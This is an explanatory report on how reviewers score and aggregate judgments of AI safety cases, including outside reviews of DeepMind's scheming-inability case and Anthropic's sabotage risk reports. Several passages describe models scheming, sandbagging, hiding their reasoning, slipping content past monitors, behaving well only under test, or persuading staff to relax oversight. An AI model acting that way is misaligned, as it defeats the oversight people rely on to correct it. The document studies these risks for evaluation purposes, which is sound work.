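Reviewers who score alone can't copy each other, but their errors still aren't independent because they all read the same document. If the developer ran test B on an outdated version of the model and the safety case doesn't mention it, all five reviewers will probably score the test too high.

The first section gave the standard deviation of an average when reviewers' errors are correlated. Squaring it gives the variance, where σ² is the variance of each reviewer's error and ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors:

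variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

For five reviewers:

- at ρ = 0, the variance is σ² × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2σ²
- at ρ = 0.5, the variance is σ² × (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.6σ²

With a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are therefore equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Adding more reviewers doesn't help much, because the variance can't fall below 0.5σ². Lowering the correlation to 0.3 would reduce the variance for five reviewers to 0.44σ². A company could lower the correlation by giving one reviewer the raw test logs, having another rerun part of a test, and choosing a third from outside the company.

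A committee that ignores shared errors will also be too confident. At ρ = 0.5, the reviewers share half of their error variance, so the scatter between their scores reflects only the other half. Estimating the variance of the average from that scatter would give 0.5σ² ÷ 5, or 0.1σ², which is a sixth of the true figure.

### Three ways to combine the same scores

In this invented example, five reviewers, A to E, separately score a safety case from 0 to 10 on four dimensions. The developer argues that the model can't help a novice break into a company's network, because it failed the relevant tests. The next section discusses which dimensions suit real AI safety cases.

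| Dimension | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the right skills | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8.2 | 8 |
| The test records are accurate | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 | 8 |
| The testers tried hard enough | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 3 |
| The results apply to real use | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 7 |

Four of the five reviewers think the testers gave up too soon. Whether the case passes depends on the aggregation rule:

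- **Mean.** The case passes if all 20 scores average at least 6. They average 6.95, so it passes.
- **Median with a floor.** The case passes only if the median on every dimension is at least 5. The median for the testers' effort is 3, so it fails.
- **Single-reviewer veto.** The case fails if any reviewer gives any dimension 2 or less. Reviewer B gave the testers' effort a 2, so it fails.

Asking for an overall verdict might not have revealed the problem. Each reviewer's four scores average between 6.5 and 7.75. If the reviewers voted according to their averages, the committee would approve the case unanimously.

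Now suppose only B had noticed the problem, and the scores for the testers' effort were 7, 2, 8, 7 and 7. The mean of all 20 scores rises to 7.55 and the median for that dimension rises to 7, so the case passes under both of those rules. Only the veto stops it, and whether that is the right result depends on whether B has found a real gap or misread the test log.

### When averaging works

Averaging scores suits hiring because each trait adds something to a person's performance, so strengths can often make up for weaknesses. An unpunctual salesperson who charms customers may still be a good hire.

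A strong claim in the safety case can't make up for a weak one. If the testers barely tried, the model's failures reveal little about what it can do, however accurately someone recorded them. Suppose the case depends on four claims with probabilities of 95%, 95%, 30% and 90%. The chance that all four are true can't be higher than 30%, the probability of the weakest, and is about 24% if the claims are independent. Averaging the four gives 77.5%, which makes the case look much stronger than it is.

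Setting a minimum score for each claim catches a very weak claim, but it can miss the combined doubt from several slightly uncertain ones. Four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, might all meet the minimum, yet the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. The committee therefore needs to consider the argument as a whole after scoring its parts.

A developer might argue both that the model can't do the harmful task and that its safeguards would block the attempt. If either argument is enough by itself, a gap in the other need not defeat the case. The committee should therefore decide before scoring which dimensions a case must pass. Similarly, under the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a board identifies make-or-break assessments and considers them first. NIH's limit based on importance also prevents a strength from offsetting a critical weakness, though it applies to only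 one factor.

### The price of a veto

A veto protects against a gap that only one reviewer sees, but it gives every reviewer many chances to stop a sound case by mistake. Five reviewers who score four dimensions make 20 judgements. If each judgement has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound dimension, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong fail is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

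The table compares rules that require one, two or three reviewers to give the same dimension a failing score. When three out of five do so, the median score falls below the pass mark. The table assumes that each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a real gap.

| Reviewers who must fail the same dimension | Sound cases stopped | Real gaps caught |
|---|---|---|
| One (veto) | 64% | 92% |
| Two | 9% | 66% |
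| Three (median) | 0.5% | 32% |

The veto adds little for gaps that are easy to see, because the three-reviewer rule already catches 94% of them when each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing one. It is most valuable for gaps that need rare expertise to spot. If reviewers share errors, both of the veto's figures fall, because reviewers then tend to make the same mistakes and miss the same gaps.

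Frequent false alarms could also weaken the veto over time. Suppose 10 of every 100 safety cases have a fatal gap. A veto would stop about nine of those ten, but also about 58 of the 90 sound cases, so only about one stop in seven would be justified. Managers might treat vetoes as a nuisance, and reviewers who work for the company might stop using them.

The company can reduce this problem by letting one failing score pause the decision instead of ending it. The reviewer writes down the doubt, and the developer has to answer it, perhaps by giving the testers two more days with the model. All five reviewers then score the case again in private, and the committee applies the median with a floor. This way, a false alarm delays the decision by a few days, and a gap that only one reviewer noticed gets investigated. That reviewer could be right and still fail to persuade two colleagues, so the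 committee should send her unresolved doubt to whoever makes the release decision.

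## What can reviewers score in an AI safety case, and do their scores agree?

The last example used invented dimensions. The scoring schemes that engineers have written come mostly from driverless cars, aircraft and nuclear power, and they have reviewers score each claim separately. An AI company could adapt them fairly easily. It is much less clear whether two reviewers using the same scheme would give similar scores.

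### Process, practice and evidence

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives each claim in its safety case two scores, which *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) calls procedural support and implementation support. Procedural support depends on whether the company has specified a process that backs the claim. Implementation support depends on whether the company can show that its staff applied the process. Assessors also score the status of each piece of evidence, independently of how well it supports a claim.

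An AI company could use the same split for the claim "We test every new version of the model for hacking skills before release." If the company has a detailed written procedure, procedural support is high. But if a reviewer finds in the logs that testers skipped half the required attempts on the latest version, implementation support is low. If the test report is also an unsigned draft, the reviewer marks down the status of the evidence too. A single score wouldn't show that the company needs both another week of testing and a signature on the report.

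Implementation support can also be high while procedural support is low, as when a diligent engineer tests the model thoroughly without a written procedure. The claim may be true of this version, but the company can't count on the next version being tested as thoroughly.

All three scores can be high even if the company ran the wrong tests, as long as it followed an excellent procedure. Schnelle and colleagues describe their method as a starting point for judging the credibility of a whole case, and not conclusive on its own. Its main purpose is to help a company keep improving its safety case, where scoring errors matter less than they would in a release decision.

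According to a company statement quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), an outside testing firm, TÜV SÜD, reviewed Waymo's policies for managing and assessing its safety case and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. Such an audit can confirm that assessors follow the rules, but they can still score the same claim differently.

Scoring the evidence separately is especially useful when a developer writes the argument before the evidence exists. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The decision was whether to fund more work, so the case argued only that RobotCorp could show the agent to be safe once it had added the specified controls and gathered the evidence. A reviewer could reasonably score that argument high and its evidence low, which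 would support funding the work but not releasing the agent.

### Does the argument hold?

Waymo's scores for individual claims don't show whether the claims together establish that the system is safe. Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants, starts with that question. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they require an argument to be valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound, meaning that its premises are also true, or at least that reviewers have compelling reasons to believe them.

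Bloomfield and Rushby say that an argument step whose premises only "strongly suggest" its conclusion is either a fallacy or missing a premise, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. The missing premise often belongs in a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step works.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues, gives an example from a safety case about cyberattacks, in which the developer claims it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the developer shuts the model down within one more. These add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, which the developer states as a side-claim. Because the side-claim is written down, a reviewer can question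 it, for example by asking who is on duty at the weekend.

Assurance 2.0 restricts how an argument can be structured, so software can check much of its validity. The argument's diagram must be connected, with one main claim at the top, and each branch must end in evidence, a stated assumption or something similar. Reviewers can therefore spend their time on the premises, where they are more likely to disagree.

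Bloomfield and Rushby also split the use of evidence into two steps. The first goes from the evidence to a claim about something measured, such as "The model solved none of the 20 tasks in test A." The second goes from that claim to one about something useful, such as "The model lacks the skills that a network intruder needs." Reviewers who have seen the records will rarely dispute the first claim, so a score for the evidence should mainly reflect the second step.

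### How far does the evidence favour the claim?

A reviewer can believe a claim for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence in front of her. Assurance 2.0 therefore asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(*E* | *C*) ÷ P(*E* | not *C*)],

where P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing evidence *E* if claim *C* is true. The measure is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way, and it rises as the evidence favours the claim more strongly.

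Suppose a safety case claims that a model can't help a novice break into a network, and the evidence is that the model failed the tests. If the claim is true, the model had a 95% chance of failing. If the claim is false, the chance depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. The last two columns show how confident a reviewer should be in the claim after the tests if she was 50% or 90% confident before them.

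| | Chance of failing if the claim is false | Ratio | Good's measure (base 10) | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers barely tried | 50% | 1.9 | 0.28 | 66% | 94% |
| Testers tried hard | 5% | 19 | 1.28 | 95% | 99% |

An optimist who reads about careless testing ends up 94% confident in the claim, and a neutral reader of careful testing ends up 95% confident. A committee that asked only for confidence would get almost the same number from both, even though the careless testing added just four points to the optimist's confidence. Asking for the ratio shows the difference, and also lets reviewers who start with different opinions of the developer agree about how strong the test evidence is.

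Reviewers who don't want to invent probabilities can make the same comparison in words. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes evidence as giving "weak" or "moderate" confirmation of a claim.

A second test adds the most support for a claim when its result would be surprising if the claim were false. If test B resembles test A, a model that failed A would probably fail B too, so reviewers learn little from the second failure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that a company watching for new attacks could combine automated analysis of criminals' chat groups with reports shared by corporate security teams. The combination is most useful if each source reveals attacks that the other misses.

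Testing provides limited evidence even for simpler machines. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again is about 50%. The target for an airliner system is about one critical failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers have other reasons to expect few critical faults. If engineers are 95% confident that there are none, a failure-free test lets them predict failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the test.

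That confidence depends on what Bloomfield and Rushby call "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. Nobody understands a frontier AI model that well, and their 2024 paper leaves the new problems of machine learning to other work. Reviewers who apply Assurance 2.0 to an AI model should therefore expect weaker support for the safety case's main claim, even when the documentation is complete.

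### Keeping count of doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, proposes recording defeaters in the safety case, along with what the developer did about them. While a defeater remains open, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. For example, one open doubt about the shutdown procedure would leave the top-level claim, "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", unsupported.

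*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, proposed by Goodenough and colleagues, that reports the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. A case with ten known defeaters, nine of them resolved, scores 9|10. A team that found only two defeaters and resolved both scores 2|2, which looks better even though the team may have barely searched for them. The measure also counts a spelling mistake in a test log the same as a flaw in the central argument.

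A committee would learn more from a list of the defeaters its reviewers found than from the number of defeaters. If the reviewers search separately, the committee can also see how many of them found each defeater. If five reviewers each find a serious defeater that nobody else noticed, they have probably missed others.

### A trial on a cyber-misuse case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an existing template for arguing that a model can't cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They focused on the seven-day shutdown claim and considered two defeaters. The first is that monitoring may not find a new kind of attack within a day, because such attacks have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. The second is that managers under pressure to keep the model online might ignore the shutdown procedure, even though it worked in a test.

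They then calculated confidence in the seven-day claim from seven probabilities. Three measure how well the evidence supports each step, three cover the side-claims about that evidence, and the seventh covers the side-claim that the steps follow without delay. One method multiplies the probabilities. A more cautious method subtracts the doubts from 100%, so seven doubts of 5% each leave confidence of at least 65%. With illustrative values that included 60% for monitoring and 80% for the shutdown, the first method gave 20% and the second gave zero.

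Having 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, because a total doubt of 5%, split seven ways, leaves about 0.7% for each. The claim was a small piece of a much larger safety case, and one of its parts was a prediction about whether executives would switch off a profitable product. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures. They conclude that people can use the results to compare versions of an argument or decide where more work is needed, but not as a reliable measure of confidence in the whole argument.

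Both methods also penalise thoroughness. If a developer splits a vague step into three precise ones and admits a little doubt about each, the argument improves but the calculated confidence can fall.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use, objecting that both largely ignore why an argument has several parts. Suppose a company looks for a flaw by testing its software and by analysing its code, and each check would miss the flaw 10% of the time. Multiplying the two confidences of 90% gives 81%, as if the second check had reduced confidence. If the misses are independent, the chance that both checks miss the flaw is only 1%. Their new method uses different formulas depending on, for example, whether the parts cover separate situations or check the same thing in different ways.

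The original trial also used probabilities to decide which doubt to investigate first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues added the probability that a defeater would hold to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divided by the effort needed, with effort on a scale from 0 to 1:

- slow detection: (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38
- managers ignoring the procedure: (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85

The team should therefore look into slow detection first. The inputs were illustrative, and the gain in confidence barely affects the result because its values are much smaller than the others. Barrett, Fox and colleagues advise teams to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

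### Fifty experts from one language model

Barrett, Fox and colleagues had neither access to human experts nor time to engage them, so they tried the Delphi method with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as technology futurist or macroeconomist.
2. Each copy read a description of the question and gave a probability.
3. If the answers had a standard deviation below 10 percentage points, the procedure stopped. Otherwise, each copy received a summary of all the answers and tried again, for up to five rounds.
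4. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

They first tried the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The resulting forecasts were better calibrated than the site's, meaning their stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the human forecasters sometimes had more than six months of newer information. But calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40% of the events happened, someone who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

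The researchers then asked about eight defeaters in the cyber-misuse template. The procedure put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It put the eighth, that models scheme and so get around fine-tuning, at 19%. The standard deviation for each defeater was 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs.

Those small deviations show that the procedure is repeatable, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues consider one of its main benefits, but it could still be wrong because all 50 "experts" are the same model and presumably share its blind spots. The amount of disagreement also depends partly on the model's randomness setting, which the researchers raised to get more varied opinions. The weighting also reduces the influence of a copy that revises its answer for a good reason.

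The forecasting test is also a poor guide to how well language models judge defeaters. Metaculus questions have a date and a clear answer. Two of the defeaters were that "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" and that evaluators "may bias tasks under pressure", and no event would show whether 71% was a good estimate for the first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues say more work is needed to establish whether language models can judge such questions reliably. For now, they expect human experts to take part, with or without help from models.

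Language models can also criticise an argument in words. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to prompt four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed assurance cases (a broader category that includes safety cases) from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but also invented some details and made comments too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed.

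Much stronger models have since appeared, so that ranking is out of date. The study measured whether reviews were coherent, useful and informative, which doesn't show whether two reviewers would reach the same judgement. For a release committee, the best use of a model is probably to suggest defeaters for people to check, because ruling out a false suggestion takes a few minutes, while missing a real defeater could have much worse consequences.

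### Grading a company's policy

Fixed criteria reached AI governance through attempts to grade companies' safety frameworks, the policies that say how a company will test its models and limit their risks. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the policy would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility), and whether it allows for uncertainty (robustness).
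- **Adherence:** whether the commitments are achievable (feasibility), whether the company is likely to keep them (compliance), and whether the staff responsible have enough resources and autonomy (empowerment).
- **Assurance:** whether outsiders can understand the commitments (transparency) and whether third parties examine them (external scrutiny).

The rubric divides these criteria into 21 indicators, such as whether the product team could interfere with safety staff. Alaga and colleagues suggest experts could apply it in a survey, a Delphi study or an audit with access to confidential information. They advise against a single overall grade, because a policy with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else.

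A framework is a general policy, while a safety case is about a particular system, so a good grade for one is little evidence that the other is good. The rubric is still a useful warning for designing a scale, because each grade combines how fully the policy meets the criterion, how much room for improvement remains and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. Two reviewers might both give a C, one because of a gap in the policy and the other because the company seems to have made too little effort. Alaga and colleagues expect inconsistent scores, and they think reviewers will find the middle grades hardest to tell apart.

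Scoring simpler facts should produce more agreement, but the scores may matter less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores whether a framework contains particular commitments, not whether they are good. A company can score well for promising outside audits even if it picks auditors without enough expertise. Reviewers can still disagree on this scale, because the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

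### Do reviewers agree?

None of this work measured how closely human reviewers of an AI safety case agree. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had no human panel, Alaga and colleagues graded only hypothetical frameworks, and the six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did not score it on fixed dimensions. The closest evidence comes from the two groups of cybersecurity experts described earlier, whose final judgments differed widely, but the groups had only five experts in total.

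Reviewers may also disagree about whole cases. Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers assume, and some resort to checking the presentation instead of the argument. Two reviewers who did this might well agree about the presentation without having assessed the argument.

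A company that wants to measure agreement should be careful with simple percentages. Suppose two reviewers separately judge 40 claims, and each accepts 36 and rejects four. They give the same verdict on 34 claims, or 85%, which sounds good. But two people who each accepted 90% of claims at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

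kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this example, the two reviewers rejected seven claims between them, but only one of those was rejected by both. The company should want to know about the other six, which the 85% figure hides.

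A safety case contains many claims, so a company could calculate kappa from a single case if the reviewers score the claims before discussing them. It could also calculate kappa separately for each dimension. If reviewers agree about the test records but not about whether the results apply to real use, the company knows which part of the argument to improve or which scale to define better.

### Is a rough number worse than none?

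Some critics think that putting numbers on safety arguments makes them look more certain than they are. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records. Some methods also gave implausible results.

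Many practitioners share these doubts. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 people interviewed had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could reliably represent a body of qualitative evidence. The one supporter had used a method based on networks of conditional probabilities and found that experts could give useful estimates for it.

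Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples of problems with both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and this hidden disagreement contributed to the failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had serious, well-founded concerns about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

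Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found for other methods, partly because it applies only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. The validation that the critics asked for would still require showing that cases with higher calculated confidence turn out to be safer, which is hard to do when serious accidents are rare.

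A release committee can justify its scores more modestly, as a way to find where reviewers disagree. If one reviewer gives the testers' effort a 3 and another gives it an 8, the committee knows where to start its discussion, even if neither number corresponds to a probability of harm. For this purpose, the scores need only be consistent enough that a large gap usually reflects a real difference of opinion. Two people who hold the same view may still choose different numbers, so it would help to have short written descriptions for several points on the scale and a reason next to each score.

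That defence fails once the company sets a pass mark. If a median of 5 allows a release and a median of 4 blocks it, the difference between those scores has to reflect a difference in safety, so the scores need the validation the critics demand. A company could still use a pass mark as a practical rule for when to stop and investigate, but it shouldn't present a score above the mark as evidence that the model is safe.

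## What happened when outside reviewers examined real AI safety cases?

Outside reviewers have examined safety cases from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They found gaps, and Anthropic revised its documents in response. But none of the reviews includes the scores each reviewer reached alone, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed before they talked.

### DeepMind's argument

The first section introduced DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned. The argument's first premise is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

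DeepMind supported the first premise mainly by comparing the model with an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes the premise that a model can't scheme if it lacks either stealth or awareness of its situation. That premise makes the safety case seem robust, because the awareness tests can still support the conclusion if the stealth tests turn out to be flawed. But a model with little awareness could find the information it needs in its instructions, and one with little stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight.

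### Six reviewers and four person-months

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

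After some background reading, each member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then worked through it using Assurance 2.0, the method described in the previous section. Members checked the scope and logic, described the system the case was supposed to cover, and listed ways a model could cause harm. They also wrote counter-cases, which are arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

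The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. This is a good way to find gaps, but it makes the number of gaps a poor measure of how dangerous the model was.

Some of the gaps were basic. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose a threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind had not specified whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The argument dealt only with harm through scheming, although the main claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model.

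The CrowdStrike failure described in the first section illustrates this last gap. The reviewers also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they show that a company can cause great damage without stealth, although Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold. They are evidence against DeepMind's broad claim, but weaker evidence on whether a scheming model would need stealth. DeepMind could narrow the claim to scheming, as the reviewers suggest, but it would then need a separate argument about accidents.

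DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' published list, including that a model might act too fast for human oversight. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the near future anyway, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues therefore judged the case incomplete.

### Weighing the tests

Two of the six reviewers rated DeepMind's tests on the three dimensions from the first section, which the paper calls proxy validity, benchmark performance and transfer. They used five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The categories describe the strength of the evidence, not how likely the claim is to be true.

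| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity: the tests measure the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| Benchmark performance: the model did badly on them | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer: the model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests. In nine of the eleven, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Most of the tests also lasted a single session, whereas a model with a memory could learn about its situation gradually over many sessions.

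Most of the useful evidence came from two of the five stealth tests: one in which the model had to cover its tracks, and one in which it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A third measured persuasion more than stealth, and models swayed people's decisions in 35–56% of attempts without being caught. DeepMind also had no proof that its models weren't deliberately doing badly on tests (sandbagging).

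Scoring the three dimensions separately showed that the step from the tests to real use was the weakest. A single grade for "the evidence" would have hidden this. The two reviewers said the ratings themselves were not directly useful, but they valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from different angles. They left numerical estimates out of their main findings because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

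The paper gives one rating per claim, so readers can't calculate how often the two reviewers agreed. When two members checked the argument's logic, each took a different branch and then criticised the other's work. This saved time, but it did not produce two separate judgements of the same claim.

### What the reviewers noticed alone

Barrett and colleagues report that the members' notes from their first, solitary reading, at least once pooled, already contained many of the concerns the team later developed. The members could also already see that the safety case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance spotted more of the problems at once.

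At the end of the project, the team went back to the notes and found four significant points that six weeks of structured work had not developed:

- The case asks whether the model can scheme, but not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability might be partial.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
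- DeepMind presents an inability argument, but part of it depends on human oversight.

A company that can't spare four person-months could learn a lot from having reviewers read the safety case separately for a few days. It should keep their first notes and check them again before the release decision, since this team might otherwise have forgotten those four points.

The evidence for this is limited. The reviewers judged their own early notes after they knew what the full review had found, and a vague remark can look perceptive in hindsight. They had also studied the assessment method the week before, so they knew what a complete case should contain. The paper does not report how many doubts each person wrote down or how many people noticed each problem, numbers that would help a company decide how many readers it needs.

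There was also no comparison team that discussed the case without reading it alone first. The recommendation to assess individually and then discuss therefore rests on the reviewers' experience and on evidence from other fields. Their advice to judge the residual risk (the risk left by unresolved doubts) before reading the developer's assessment of it has the same basis. They couldn't try this because DeepMind had not published such an assessment.

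### An unclear link to the release

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, which summarises how DeepMind built and tested the model, cites the case. But DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

The dates don't settle the question either. According to Fortune (2025), Google released the model in March 2025 without a model card and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. The published safety case appeared in May, too late for the first public release, although DeepMind's staff may have seen the test results or a draft earlier. The outside review followed in April 2026, so it could not have affected that release.

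The reviewers say that if they'd had more contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had much more contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments. Anthropic presents these arguments in risk reports, which have the main parts of a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

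In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged 16 claims on three dimensions. *Adequacy of information* is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and fully, *analytical rigor* is whether the reasoning supports the claim, and *agreement* is whether METR believes the claim, using evidence from any source.

METR graded information and rigor by how much any problems affected the main conclusion. A claim was "sufficient" if it had at most minor problems, "non-critical" if it had a significant problem that left the main conclusion standing, and "critical" if a problem made METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. This is easier to apply than a scale from A to F, but it ties each score to the overall verdict. A reviewer who already believes the risk is low will rarely call a problem critical, however bad the reasoning is. This could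 cause the halo effect that separate scores are meant to prevent.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it disputed part of the argument. Anthropic thought Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, partly because it would have to plan the deception without writing down any of its thoughts. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might not require a plan, because training could teach a model not to mention the goal. The model might also recognise safety tests without any visible reasoning, and behave well only during them.

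METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a factual error. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to conceal its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers who saw only the published document would probably have missed the error.

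METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. This is a good use of separate judgement, because people who don't know the official answer can't repeat it. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had resolved more issues than these totals suggest, because some of the remaining ones were new. Many of the issues concerned how well Anthropic had argued its case, so fewer issues don't necessarily mean a safer model.

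### The review of Opus 4.6

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was more critical of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims judged | 16 | 15 |
| Significant problems with the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Significant problems with the information | 3 | 0 |
| METR fully agreed | 14 | 9 |
| METR agreed that overall risk was very low | Yes | Yes |

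The comparison is not entirely fair, because Anthropic had already revised the report in the first column but not the one in the second. After seeing METR's draft review, Anthropic produced a new version in six days, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. In one of the significant issues, METR had asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

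One dispute was about a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But three had first said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The five may also have misunderstood the question at first, but a reader who saw only "0 of 16" would not know that almost a third of the group had first said the opposite.

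METR also relied on evidence that a committee could not have had before release. The public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that evidence.

### A weak argument for a conclusion METR accepted

In May 2026, METR agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's report provided little evidence about this risk, because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and its argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it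 completely.

METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. The later evidence that persuaded it included its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field. The absence of such reports is weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

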